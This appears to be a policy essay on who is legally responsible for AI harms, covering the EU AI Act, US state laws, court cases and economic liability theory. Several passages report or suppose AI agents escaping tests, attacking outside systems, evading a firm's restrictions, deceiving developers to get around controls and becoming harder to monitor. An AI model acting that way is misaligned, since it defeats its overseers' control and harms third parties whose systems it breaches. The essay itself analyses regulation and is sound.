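A third group would regulate both development and use, and hold each party responsible for what it controls. They think it is a mistake to look for a single responsible party, because several parties handle a model and each has a different opportunity to prevent harm.

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web software Drupal, proposes in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that developers be responsible for testing and for the decision to release a model, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. Sites that distribute models would be responsible for showing where each file came from and that it was intact. Buytaert compares this with road safety, where carmakers certify that their vehicles meet government standards, drivers pass a test, and states limit how much a driver may drink.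 In many states a bar can also be liable if it served a visibly drunk customer who went on to hurt someone.

Buytaert believes Drupal's maintainers are responsible for how they handle security holes in the code, but not for a fraudulent website that somebody builds with Drupal. They keep a security hole private until they have a fix and can tell site owners to upgrade.

### Four principles and their conflicts

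Teichmann explains the EU AI Act's division of duties by four principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Under the control principle, a party's responsibility grows with its control over a system's design or operation. Foreseeability places a duty on whoever can reasonably predict the harm. A developer can foresee that criminals will ask a language model for malware, and a hospital that doctors will trust a diagnostic tool too much. The benefit principle resembles the polluter-pays rule, so a bank that saves money through automated credit scoring should spend some of it on checks. Capability refers to skill, money and technical access. A developer can retrain a model that reveals personal data, while a company that uses the model through an API can't inspect its internal workings.

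The four principles often work together, as Teichmann says they do, but they conflict over open-weight models. The AI Act relaxes some duties for developers that publish their weights, on the reasoning that they no longer control how others use the model. But these developers can still foresee misuse, had the skill to test for it before release, and gave up control voluntarily. If losing control were enough to end a duty, a developer could shed responsibility for a dangerous model by publishing it. Buytaert avoids this result by treating release as a decision the developer controls.

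Small firms are another difficulty. Suppose a five-person startup fine-tunes a free open-weight model to give legal advice. The startup controls the change, can foresee the use and keeps the profit, but it can't afford to retrain the original model. Teichmann suggests that such a firm might document the model's limits and test its own narrow use, while the original developer corrects the fundamental faults. The developer would then have to pay for the expensive work even though the startup collects the fees.

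For doubtful cases, Teichmann recommends asking who controls the relevant aspect of the model and can fix it. This in effect ranks control and capability above the other two principles. That ranking makes sense for deciding who should do the work, since a party that only profits may be unable to do it. Benefit is a better guide to who should pay. Reed and colleagues propose similar criteria but leave out benefit. They would divide responsibility by each party's contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm.

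### The least-cost avoider

The economic theory of law replaces several principles with a single test, which is who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Under this test, that party, called the least-cost avoider, should bear the cost when the harm occurs. It then has a financial reason to take the precaution, and society doesn't pay for a more expensive one.

Suppose a flaw in a model lets strangers extract customers' addresses from any product built on it. The developer can remove the flaw for $10 million. If it doesn't, 5,000 deployers must each spend $20,000 on a filter, for a total of $100 million. If both remedies work equally well, the developer is the least-cost avoider, and society saves $90 million when the developer fixes the flaw. With only 500 deployers, the two remedies would cost the same. If the flaw would do only $6 million of harm across all 5,000 deployers, neither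 remedy would be worth its price.

Now suppose the model recommends drug doses that are safe for adults but dangerous for small children. This time the deployers are the least-cost avoiders. Each deployer knows whether it treats children, and only 200 of the 5,000 do. If each of those 200 spends $20,000 on checking doses against the patient's age and weight, the total is $4 million. The developer can't tell which deployers treat children, and investigating all 5,000 at $5,000 each would cost it $25 million, not including any fix. The developer could instead train the model never to recommend a dose, but the other 4,800 deployers would then lose a useful function unnecessarily.

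Engineers meet the same problem with physical machines. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In the care home, it needs limits on the force it uses when touching frail people. In the factory, the most important control may be a way to disable its autonomy before maintenance staff come near. One of the three researchers advised on an electric motor that a carmaker could install in several arrangements, and analysing every possible use proved harder than analysing one actual design.

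In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, the firm a16z objects to a blunt version of the test, warning that some people will always pick the developer because users can't rewrite a model's weights. A developer that feared lawsuits might then refuse broad categories of requests or make its answers more generic. The calculation should include this lost usefulness. If the developer's $10 million fix for the leaking addresses also removed functions worth $95 million to customers, the total cost would be $105 million, and the deployers' filters would be slightly cheaper. In practice, nobody can measure lost usefulness so exactly, and each party has a reason to exaggerate its own costs.

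To avoid such arguments in every case, a16z proposes a presumption that users are liable for what they prompt a model to produce. A plaintiff could overcome it where the developer was clearly responsible, for example because it designed the product to do wrong. The presumption makes sense for a user who commits fraud, since that user could have prevented the harm by not doing so, but not for a patient who asks an ordinary question and receives a dangerous answer, since the patient could not have taken any precaution.

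### Three harms

A bank might use a model to help decide who gets a loan, and reject qualified applicants from one ethnic group more often than others. The bank chose this use, holds the applications and can compare the results for different groups. It can also have people make the decisions again. The developer can reduce general biases and tell the bank what its own tests found, but it doesn't know who applies to this bank or how the bank defines a good borrower. The bank should therefore bear the main duty. If hundreds of banks discovered the same bias, one correction by the developer might take less work than hundreds of separate ones, although each bank would still have to check its own decisions.

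A person who seeks a model's help with a weapon that could kill thousands is, strictly speaking, the least-cost avoider, since they need only give up the plan. But a lawsuit is unlikely to deter someone planning mass murder, and that person could never pay for the damage. Assigning a legal duty to the least-cost avoider is useful only if that party will respond to it. If the person is using a tutoring company's chatbot, the company could respond, but it probably employs nobody who can tell dangerous biology from homework. The developer can filter the training data, train the model to refuse and, if it hosts the model, screen the conversation.

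Once a developer has published the weights, most of these opportunities are gone. For this reason, Buytaert, who strongly favours open weights, makes an exception to his layered approach. He would let a government block a release if it had clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The second condition would fail if people could download an equivalent model from another country. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was that dangerous, but he thought it was only a matter of time.

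The third harm involves an agent, a system that uses a model to pursue a goal by taking actions. Suppose a software firm tells its agent to tidy a database, and the agent deletes a customer's records. The model wrote the command, but as Buytaert points out, a command runs only if the agent's tools and the database allow it. The firm could have withheld permission to delete, required a person's approval or kept a backup, each at little cost. The developer can't take any of these precautions because it doesn't run the database, so the firm is normally the least-cost avoider.

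That might change if the agent got around restrictions the firm had set up competently. Reed and colleagues explain that an agent's user sets the goal while the agent chooses the means, so its actions can be hard to predict. A person's legal responsibility for a machine's failure generally depends on whether the risk was foreseeable and what precautions the person took. If the firm took sensible precautions, the remaining cause is the model's tendency to evade limits, which the developer is better placed to find and reduce.

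### Firms that modify a model

A downstream developer can change who is able to prevent a harm, because fine-tuning a model can weaken its refusals, and the original developer's precautions may then no longer work. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) considered how governments should respond. There are many such developers. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of what the original training cost, yet most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues had examined improved test results by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Confirmed cases of harm from modified models were surprisingly scarce, however, partly because it is difficult to trace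 an injury to a particular modification.

Governments could directly regulate firms that modify models. A firm might have to register, avoid training a model on weapons data, or show that its version was still within the original developer's safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe). A regulator could then act against a firm that had removed the safeguards. But the rules would apply to thousands of startups and researchers, some of whom lack the model access they would need to comply.

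Alternatively, governments could make the original developer guard against modification. The developer could screen customers, monitor and restrict fine-tuning, test how much more capable its model becomes after likely changes, and leave a margin of safety. Many developers already claim to do some of this. Williams and colleagues warn that a nervous developer might ban useful modifications or store customers' conversations for long periods. Much of this is impractical once the weights are public. And if the rules applied only to the original developer, it could set up a subsidiary to do the forbidden training.

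The remaining option is to write no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, under which injured people can sue those who wronged them. This would cost firms the least. But guidance is hard to spread among so many small firms, and courts develop tort law slowly.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and including foreseeable modifications in any duties that legislators place on original developers. They would add narrow duties for some of the firms that modify models only if modified models still caused enough harm. These duties would apply if the original model was already regulated and the firm either had knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had another reason to think the risk had become unacceptable. The firm would have to register and show that the risk had not become unacceptable or that it had dealt with the risk. The least-cost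 test leads to a similar division of duties, because the original developer can anticipate common modifications once for everybody, but a firm that deliberately removes a safeguard can prevent the resulting harm by leaving it in place.

### Can lawsuits replace duties in advance?

Tort law has an advantage over regulation because courts can deal with harms that legislators didn't predict. It also doesn't require a company that injures nobody to pay damages. If courts could reliably make the right party pay, there would be much less need for rules about testing and safeguards.

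The first obstacle is proving causation. A victim usually has to show both that a company was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. Even perfect statistics might not be enough. Suppose 200 people a year suffer a certain injury, and a defective chatbot raises the number to 300. American civil courts normally require a plaintiff to prove that a claim is more likely true than not. Each of the 300 could show only a one-in-three chance that the chatbot caused their injury, so all of them might lose, even though the chatbot had injured 100 people.

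Legislators can make causation easier to prove. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive under which, as Teichmann describes it, courts would have presumed causation if a company had broken a requirement of the AI Act meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The company could then have tried to prove otherwise. But this approach depends on duties set in advance, because the presumption applies only when a company has broken one.

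A victim may win a lawsuit against a defendant that can't pay. *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that Character.AI, a chatbot company that several families had sued, was in bankruptcy proceedings by November 2026. When several companies share the blame, the law can make any one of them pay the whole sum, which protects victims if the others are insolvent. a16z wants each defendant in AI cases to pay only for its own share of the fault. Under that rule, if a jury found a developer 30% responsible for a $10 million injury and a bankrupt startup 70% responsible, the victim would receive $3 million. Solvent startups wouldn't have to pay for other companies' mistakes, but victims would lose the money that insolvent defendants couldn't pay.

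The incentive is weaker when the damage could exceed what a developer can pay. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion, as in the earlier example, runs a 1% risk of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so society would benefit if the developer spent $1 billion to remove the risk. But the developer can lose only $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $500 million, and it has no financial reason to spend the $1 billion. The caps on damages that a16z asks lawmakers to consider would weaken the incentive further.

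Lawsuits are a plausible substitute for regulation when the victims can be identified, the losses are limited and the defendant will still be able to pay. Cases of biased lending and deleted records often meet these conditions, but an attack with a mass-casualty weapon meets almost none of them.

### What courts have done so far

Garcia v. Character Technologies, a case about a teenager's suicide, was an early test. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed. The court declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, which represented the plaintiff, the court also kept the company's two founders as defendants and found that the plaintiff had sufficiently alleged that Google gave the company significant help while knowing of the dangers.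 The parties settled before the court reached the merits.

Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling decided. Product liability applies to products, not services, so a company can avoid it if its chatbot counts as a service. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reads the decision as treating the chatbot as a product, because the claims concerned specific design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, describes the question as still open.

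OpenAI faces the largest group of cases, twelve of which a San Francisco court coordinated in February 2026. Five of the eight cases in the original motion were wrongful death claims over people aged 16 to 48, according to the Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs say that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter users and released it without enough safety testing. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that in one case, Raine, they argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. In April 2026 a federal judge let a related suit continue over a man who killed his mother and himself. The ruling settled only that the suit didn't duplicate another one in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked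 murder-suicide*.

Foreseeability is central to the suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). After the plaintiffs amended their claims, OpenAI asked the court in late November to dismiss those too. In separate suits over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI denies that it has a psychotherapist's duty to report credible threats.

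Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, eight more states followed on 14 October, and Texas joined them nine days later. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. Iowa added a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. The states can rely on OpenAI's public statements, which may be easier to prove than the cause of a particular death.

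A June 2026 order in California may also encourage plaintiffs. The judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube, finding substantial evidence that design features, rather than other people's posts, had harmed a child. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* cautions that appeals courts have yet to settle the underlying questions.

None of these rulings decided whether a chatbot caused a death. They also give little guidance on how to divide responsibility between separate companies, because OpenAI both trains the models and runs ChatGPT. In a suit over the hospital's appointment assistant, a court would have to divide blame among the developer, the software firm and the hospital.

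### Certified safety in exchange for protection

Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would not leave that work to juries. He accepts that a developer should be liable for its own accidents, such as a model that escapes from a test and defrauds people, but he objects to lawsuits against developers over what customers do. The victim of a telephone fraud can't sue the telephone company, and an electricity company is liable for a fire caused by a badly maintained line but not for a customer's misuse of the current. Ball thinks other activity will come to depend on AI as it does on these services. He adds that a court could find nearly any misuse foreseeable, since intelligence contributes to almost everything people do.

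The comparison with telephones is imperfect because a telephone company doesn't compose what the caller says. Ball's practical objections are stronger. Lawyers tend to sue whoever has the most money. If an agent sold by a small startup caused harm, they would probably sue the large developer whose model it used, however little that developer had contributed to the harm. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half of what defendants pay in tort cases, compared with 85% under the US scheme for vaccine injuries.

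Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license private bodies to set safety and security standards. Developers could choose whether to join a body, which would audit its members every year. A certified developer would be immune from tort suits over other people's misuse of its models. It would lose that protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the body withdrew its certificate. The commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer that body had certified would then lose protection. Ball included this rule to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body.

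The arrangement would give developers a reason to take precautions while leaving participation voluntary. But it would take away some victims' best chance of compensation. If a certified developer carelessly left a safeguard switched off and a swindler exploited this, the victim could sue only the swindler, unless the carelessness was extreme. a16z, which also wants to limit developers' liability, regards certification as a weak proxy for preventing harm.

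How many developers would join depends partly on the courts. Immunity from misuse claims will be worth less to developers if judges dismiss the Florida State University suits, and could be worth a great deal if the plaintiffs win. In either case, certification would not protect a company from the state lawsuits, because Ball's immunity covers tort claims but not consumer protection claims.

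## How laws in force and in draft divide the duties

The EU's AI Act places duties on every party in the supply chain. One chapter applies to companies that develop general-purpose models. Other rules apply to companies that build or use AI systems, and these depend on what the system is for. The Act uses "provider" both for the developer of a model and for a firm that builds a system on someone else's model. In the hospital example, the developer is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the appointment assistant, and the hospital is the deployer.

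### What every model developer owes

The model rules apply when a developer places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Offering the model for download, through a cloud service or through an API counts as placing it on the market. Purely internal use can also count if it is essential to a product the company offers to others or affects people's rights in the EU.

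The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the legal text as of July 2026, lists four main duties for developers. They must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, including the results, which the authorities can request. They must give separate documentation to firms that intend to build on the model. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

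These four duties help regulators, copyright holders and downstream firms do their own work, but none requires the developer to make the model safer. The developer must give the software firm, for instance, enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, although it may protect its trade secrets. The documentation covers the model's intended tasks, the rules on acceptable use, the technical requirements, and the type and origin of the training data.

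Suppose the developer's testers recorded that the model names a fatal dose of painkillers when asked in Polish. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could demand that result. The article does not give the software firm the same right to test results, so whether the firm learns of the problem depends on how much detail a "good understanding" requires. A firm that thinks it has been told too little can complain to the AI Office, and a well-supported complaint can lead to an inquiry, according to Mondaq.

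Developers that publish a model's weights under a free and open licence, and don't charge for the model, are exempt from both documentation duties. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The exemption does not cover the most capable models, whose developers must meet the Act's strictest duties even if they give the models away.

### Added duties for the most capable models

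The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their reach or possible harm could significantly affect the EU as a whole. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, though the Commission is reviewing that threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than the computing power used to train it suggests, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it matches the most advanced ones.

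A developer of such a model must:

- evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks, whether they come from the model's development, release or use
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse

The developer owes these safeguards whatever controls its customers have.

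The Act states the duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, gives the detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk. Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and reports to the AI Office on each model. The developer must also decide who in the company owns each risk, who monitors it and who checks their work.

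Signing the code is voluntary. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it meets its duties in some other adequate way. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. When the code opened for signature in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Both remained subject to the Act.

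### Firms that build on a model or use it

The rules for systems are strictest for "high-risk" uses. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include scoring loan applicants, sorting job applications, marking exams and controlling safety in critical infrastructure. A firm that builds a high-risk system has to meet detailed requirements before selling it. It must also have a written agreement with the supplier of any model inside the system, setting out the information, technical access and help the supplier will provide.

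The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out separate duties for a bank that uses such a system to score loan applicants. The bank must follow the system's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with real authority, and make sure that any data it feeds in is relevant and representative. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that AI is involved in the decision. If the bank has reason to think that the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. It must report any serious incident immediately, starting with the provider.

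Under the last two duties, the party that sees the harm informs the party further up the supply chain that may be able to correct it. These duties end at the provider of the system, so a software firm that traced a fault to the underlying model would rely on its written agreement with the developer to get help.

Certain deployers must also assess an AI system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. Uuk reports that the Commission has published a draft template for this assessment and will take comments until 15 January 2027.

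Most of these duties probably would not apply to the hospital's appointment assistant, because booking appointments is not on the list of high-risk uses. Since August 2026 the assistant has had to tell patients that they are dealing with an automated system. The hospital must also take measures to improve its staff's understanding of AI. The Act required employers to ensure a sufficient level of understanding until this year, when legislators softened the duty, partly because of the burden on small firms.

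They made that change in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that also postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. The legislators postponed them because the technical standards that companies needed were late, and so were the national bodies that would check compliance.

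The timetable for the model rules didn't change, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. So for at least 16 months, the EU can fine the developer of the model behind a credit-scoring system for breaking its duties, but can't fine the bank for breaking the deployer duties described above. France, Germany and Italy wanted nearly the reverse in 2023. The EU's data protection and equality laws still apply to the bank in the meantime, so it isn't free to discriminate.

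### When a firm takes over a provider's duties

Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that fine-tunes a model can become the provider of the modified version if it uses more than one-third of the computing power that the original training used. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 10^25. Fine-tuning usually takes so little computing power compared with the original training that hardly any firm will exceed the threshold. A firm that does has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

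Under the guidelines, whether a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider therefore depends on the size of the modification, not its effect on safety. A firm could train away a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the original computing power and not become its provider. Williams and colleagues would instead ask whether the firm had knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

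A firm can also become a provider by changing a system's purpose, even without retraining it. Suppose the hospital started using its appointment assistant to rank emergency patients by urgency, which is a high-risk use. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the hospital would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties. The software firm would no longer count as the provider of that system, but it would have to disclose known failures and give the hospital documentation and technical access for testing.

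The software firm can avoid even this by clearly stating beforehand that its product is not to be changed into a high-risk system. The hospital would then have all of a provider's duties but no right to the original provider's help. The rule reasonably discourages customers from repurposing a product against its maker's instructions, but it also gives every maker a reason to include such a statement routinely.

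### A ban that separates safeguards from use

The clearest division of duties in EU law comes from the Digital Omnibus, which bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who have not consented. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, and the law's preamble explains what each party must do.

A provider may not sell or release a system intended for this purpose. If such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of a general image generator, the provider must take reasonable and adequate precautions before releasing it. The preamble suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. A provider that keeps control of the system, for example by running it on a website, may also have to follow up reports of misuse. What counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the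 provider released the system, so a provider that can no longer reach the copies has to do less.

A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to make the forbidden images. An advertising agency doesn't break it by making ordinary pictures with a badly protected generator, or by accidentally producing a forbidden image. The deployer doesn't have to supply safeguards that the provider left out. The provider can't use its customers' promises not to make such images as a defence.

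This approach would be harder to apply to other harms. Legislators could describe the forbidden images precisely, and almost nobody has a lawful reason to make them, but malicious code has lawful uses in security testing. Courts also use preambles as a guide when interpreting a law but are not bound by them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

During the first year of the model rules, the AI Office could only talk to developers about how they were complying. It promised to treat companies that had signed the code as acting in good faith, even if they had not yet carried out all of it. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission can now demand information, test a model, require the developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover.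 Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right, because a Commission spokesman had announced the requests by 26 August (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The most likely date is 24 August, which the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The 29 August date may come from a LinkedIn post that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quotes the post and dates the Commission's own statement to 1 September.

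The Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Virkkunen as saying that about ten developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions on safety, and about 20 companies had to answer questions on copyright and training data. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The Commission also sent guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. Such requests come before any formal investigation and don't mean that a company has broken the law.

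After OpenAI and Anthropic agents attacked outside systems, the Commission sent both companies further questions in the autumn. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

These incidents expose a weakness in the Act. Its duties generally depend on placing a model on the market, but some of the agents escaped during tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Commission will not apply the rules to tests, but that they do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Act would not require precautions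 against an escape until one had happened. The Commission has a better argument where the Act mentions development directly, since developers must give notice of a powerful model before they release it and must assess risks that arise from developing it. A court may have to decide how far the Act covers models in testing.

Enforcement is also divided between regulators. The AI Office supervises all general-purpose models, as well as systems that a developer builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT. National authorities supervise most other systems and their deployers. If the hospital's assistant gave a patient dangerous advice, a national authority would deal with the software firm and the hospital, and the AI Office would deal with the developer. Each regulator would need the other's evidence to establish who was at fault.

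### State laws in the United States

Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, so states have written their own. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

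A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks and disclosing how far outside evaluators took part. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, and may not punish those who report a serious danger. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

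SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the framework, so a company that published a weak plan and followed it would comply. ARI wants federal standards to fill this gap. But SB 53 goes further than the EU on internal use. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, whether or not they sell them.

Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. A developer might therefore not have to report an agent that escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone.

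New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, was amended to follow California's law closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois, the third state with a frontier AI law, has added a requirement for outside audits of whether developers follow their plans.

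None of these laws puts duties on a hospital or bank that only uses a model. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as passed, put duties on both developers and deployers of AI systems used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Both had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Developers also had to tell deployers about known risks, and deployers had to run a risk management programme, carry out impact assessments and let people appeal decisions. The law met strong opposition, and in 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026.

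The Colorado act shows why "developer" needs a careful definition. The act defined a developer as a company that develops or substantially modifies an AI system. For a recruitment tool, that would often be the software firm that built the tool rather than the company that trained the model inside it. SB 53 would cover only the company that trained the model, and only if the model was large enough.

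### Federal proposals

Rep. Trahan's Frontier Act would create federal duties for frontier developers. Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. ARI's blueprint, by contrast, would let officials act before going to court. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, and the company has promised to make that wording more precise.

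Much of the argument in Washington is about this last point, preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but only Congress can pass a statute that displaces them. One proposal would bar states from regulating how companies build models but let states regulate how people use them, much as a16z recommends.

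Under that rule, states could still punish a lender whose software discriminated, but California and New York would probably lose their power to require safety frameworks. Unless Congress passed its own duties at the same time, nobody in the United States would be enforcing any. The line between development and use would also cause disputes. A state could plausibly describe a rule about a hosted model's filters as a rule about use, and a developer's internal use of its own agents is both development and use.

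Federal officials have sometimes intervened without waiting for a statute, and the best-documented case is their use of export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. It shows that a developer can face a sudden restriction even where no law specifies the safeguards it should have had. Because the intervention began with a formal order, it doesn't establish that the government routinely holds back releases by private request.

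### China and South Korea

China's main rules are the interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, including firms that use someone else's model through an API. Providers must use lawful training data, stop illegal output and correct the model. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. The measures do not cover research or internal use that is not offered to the public. China thus gives one party, the service provider, many of the duties that the EU divides between the developer and the software firm.

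South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the European approach. Developers may have to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life if the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations and meets other tests of capability and impact. Companies that offer AI for "high-impact" purposes such as healthcare or lending must manage risks and provide human oversight. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

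### Duties by party

| Party | EU duties in force | EU duties still to come | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of any general-purpose model | Documentation for authorities and downstream firms; copyright policy; training summary | The same duties for models released before August 2025, from August 2027 | None below 10^26 operations |
| Developer of the most capable models | Also notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | The same duties for models released before August 2025, from August 2027 | For large developers: published safety framework, release reports, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, channel for whistleblowers |
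| Firm that modifies a model | Documentation of its changes, if it used more than a third of the original computing power | None specific to modification | None, unless it meets the law's definition of a frontier developer |
| Firm that builds a system on a model | Telling users that they are dealing with AI; safeguards against forbidden intimate images | Requirements for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | None |
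| Deployer | No use for banned purposes; measures to improve staff's understanding of AI | For high-risk uses: human oversight, monitoring, logs, incident reports and, for some, a rights assessment | None |

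## Whether safety can be built in before the use is known

The EU and California both require developers to deal with severe risks before they know who will use a model or why. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a reason to doubt that this can work. They argued that whether a request is harmful usually depends on context the model doesn't have. A model will therefore help some criminals unless it is so strict that it also turns away honest users.

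### The argument from missing context

In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But a phishing email may contain only a reminder about a deadline and a request to open an attachment, as many legitimate emails do. The malicious part is the attachment, or the web page behind a link, and the attacker doesn't need to show either to the model. To stop its model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails altogether. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses are a better defence because they can be used to check the attachment or link itself.

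Their argument about pathogens is similar. Information on how to create them was already on the internet, and the harder tasks for a would-be bioterrorist are obtaining materials, growing cells without becoming infected, and spreading the pathogen. A model might help with those tasks, but most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask it would be about ordinary synthetic biology. To guarantee that it never helped a bioterrorist, the model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests.

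Even a model that never wrote anything false could help spread disinformation. A propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of real news stories and add misleading context separately. Narayanan and Kapoor cited research that found true but misleading posts on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones.

The phishing example has become weaker now that models can work as agents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a group linked to Russian espionage that used AI to register web domains, set up servers, send phishing emails and watch for successful break-ins. When one model does all of this, the combined tasks provide plenty of evidence of what the emails are for. A careful attacker can still hide the purpose by dividing the work among several accounts or companies' models.

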